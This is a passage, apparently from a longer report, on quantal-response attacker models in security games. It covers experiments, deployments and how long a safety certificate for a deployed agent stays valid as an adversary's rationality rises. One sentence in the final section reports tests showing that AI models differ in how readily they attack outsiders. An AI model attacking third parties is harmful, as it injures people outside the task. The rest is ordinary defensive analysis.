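The 27 experts were serving or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. The new model did better against them than the perfect-rationality defence in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19. When Nguyen and colleagues fitted ordinary quantal response to both groups, β was 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. The new model's advantage over MATCH shrank when either the players or the size of the game changed, and new data restored it in the larger game.

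On its own, a good fit to past choices is weak evidence for a model. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further assumptions the equilibrium version can match any pattern of behaviour in any standard one-shot game. Predicting behaviour in new games is a better test, and even the improved model failed it in about half of those games. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) notes that there is no consensus on which model comes closest to human behaviour.

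### Attackers who come back

In those experiments people had no chance to learn from their results. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues invited the same people back for five rounds over several weeks. The participants played poachers choosing one of 25 areas in a park, nine of which had rangers. About 38 people per defence completed all five rounds.

Every player faced maximin in the first round. The researchers then fitted several models to the players' choices and used those models to place the rangers in later rounds. In round two, every existing model did significantly worse than maximin. On one map, the defender's average result was −5.26 with a fitted model and −0.18 with maximin. On another map, the same model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other existing models never did.

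One of the losing models was meant to be robust, because it guarded against the worst attacker type seen so far. But the first round had tested people's responses to only a few levels of protection, and the players also adapted. They chose a similar target next time in 75 per cent of cases after a success and 52 per cent after a failure. A new model that allowed for both effects did slightly better than maximin in round two, at −0.10. As with Exp3's guarantee, a shop with a fixed floor may not survive the early losses.

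### Ports, trains and parks

The US Coast Guard has used quantal response to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) describe this as the first real-world use of the model. They had no data to fit β, so they considered values from 0.5, where the attacker is nearly random, to 4, where it is nearly rational. They chose 1.5 because the resulting defence did best on average over that range. In their model the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so a fixed defence does worse as β rises, and a certificate would have to use the top of the range.

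A team playing the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews with the same resources reported more illicit activity. The U.S. Coast Guard also reports that the new schedules removed regular patterns from the patrols. These results compare the system only with the old schedules. An and colleagues compared it with a defence against perfectly rational attackers only in simulation, so the results from the port are no evidence that quantal response caused the improvement.

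Crimes that happen often are easier to study. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reviews a 21-day trial on the Los Angeles subway in which game-theoretic patrols caught more fare evaders than the usual patrols. It also reports that a behavioural model of poachers, based on the weighted-sum idea, was only partially successful in a Ugandan national park. Rangers had recorded few snares for the size of the park and had missed others, so researchers turned to machine-learning methods that could handle such data.

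In the first field test, rangers found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, call that test inconclusive because it had no control group. In a later test, rangers went to 27 areas over eight months and found ten times as many snares per kilometre where the model predicted a high threat as where it predicted a low one. Xu and colleagues then ran tests in two more parks, and rangers in Cambodia removed over 1,000 snares in one month. These tests show that the models can predict where poachers go, but they don't compare the patrols with a worst-case defence or show how long the predictions stay accurate once poachers notice the rangers' new routes.

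### When a fitted opponent expires

A value of β describes particular people or programs at a particular time. It can rise without any change in their goals if they get better tools. A customer who used to try three ways of asking for a refund can now have an AI model write and test thousands. The UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that models differ greatly in how readily they attack outsiders, so a program's β can change even faster if its owner replaces the model that runs it.

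A small increase in β can have a large effect when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a user can send any of 10,000 messages, one of which leaves a margin of −1 while the rest leave a margin of 3.

| β | Probability of the harmful message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.54% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 94% |

If the designer accepts a risk of 1 per cent per message, the certificate holds up to β = 1.15. If the fitted value of β is 1 and it is expected to rise by 0.05 a month, the certificate should expire after three months. The expected rise is a forecast, though, and a new model could raise β by the full 0.15 in a day.

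Counting failures is a slow way to notice that β has changed. With 1,000 messages a month, the designer should expect about five harmful ones at β = 1 and ten at the limit, but ten or more will occur by chance in about one month in 20 even if β hasn't changed. A certificate therefore needs conditions that end it early, such as a supplier changing its software or a sudden increase in the number of different requests a customer tries.

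Another option is to keep refitting the model. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) includes a method in which a computer network's defender keeps adapting its conjectures while it plays against a persistent attacker. Refitting keeps the model current but doesn't restore any reserve the agent has already used.

An expiry date helps with this because the agent knows it in advance. The designer can treat the date as the deadline in a reach-avoid game whose target is the safe set for the full action bound. A shop losing $1,000 a day with 8.3 units in hand would have to slow its losses or rebuild its reserve before the certificate expired. If the full action bound leaves no safe set, the designer has to close some of the third parties' channels before that date or stop the agent safely.
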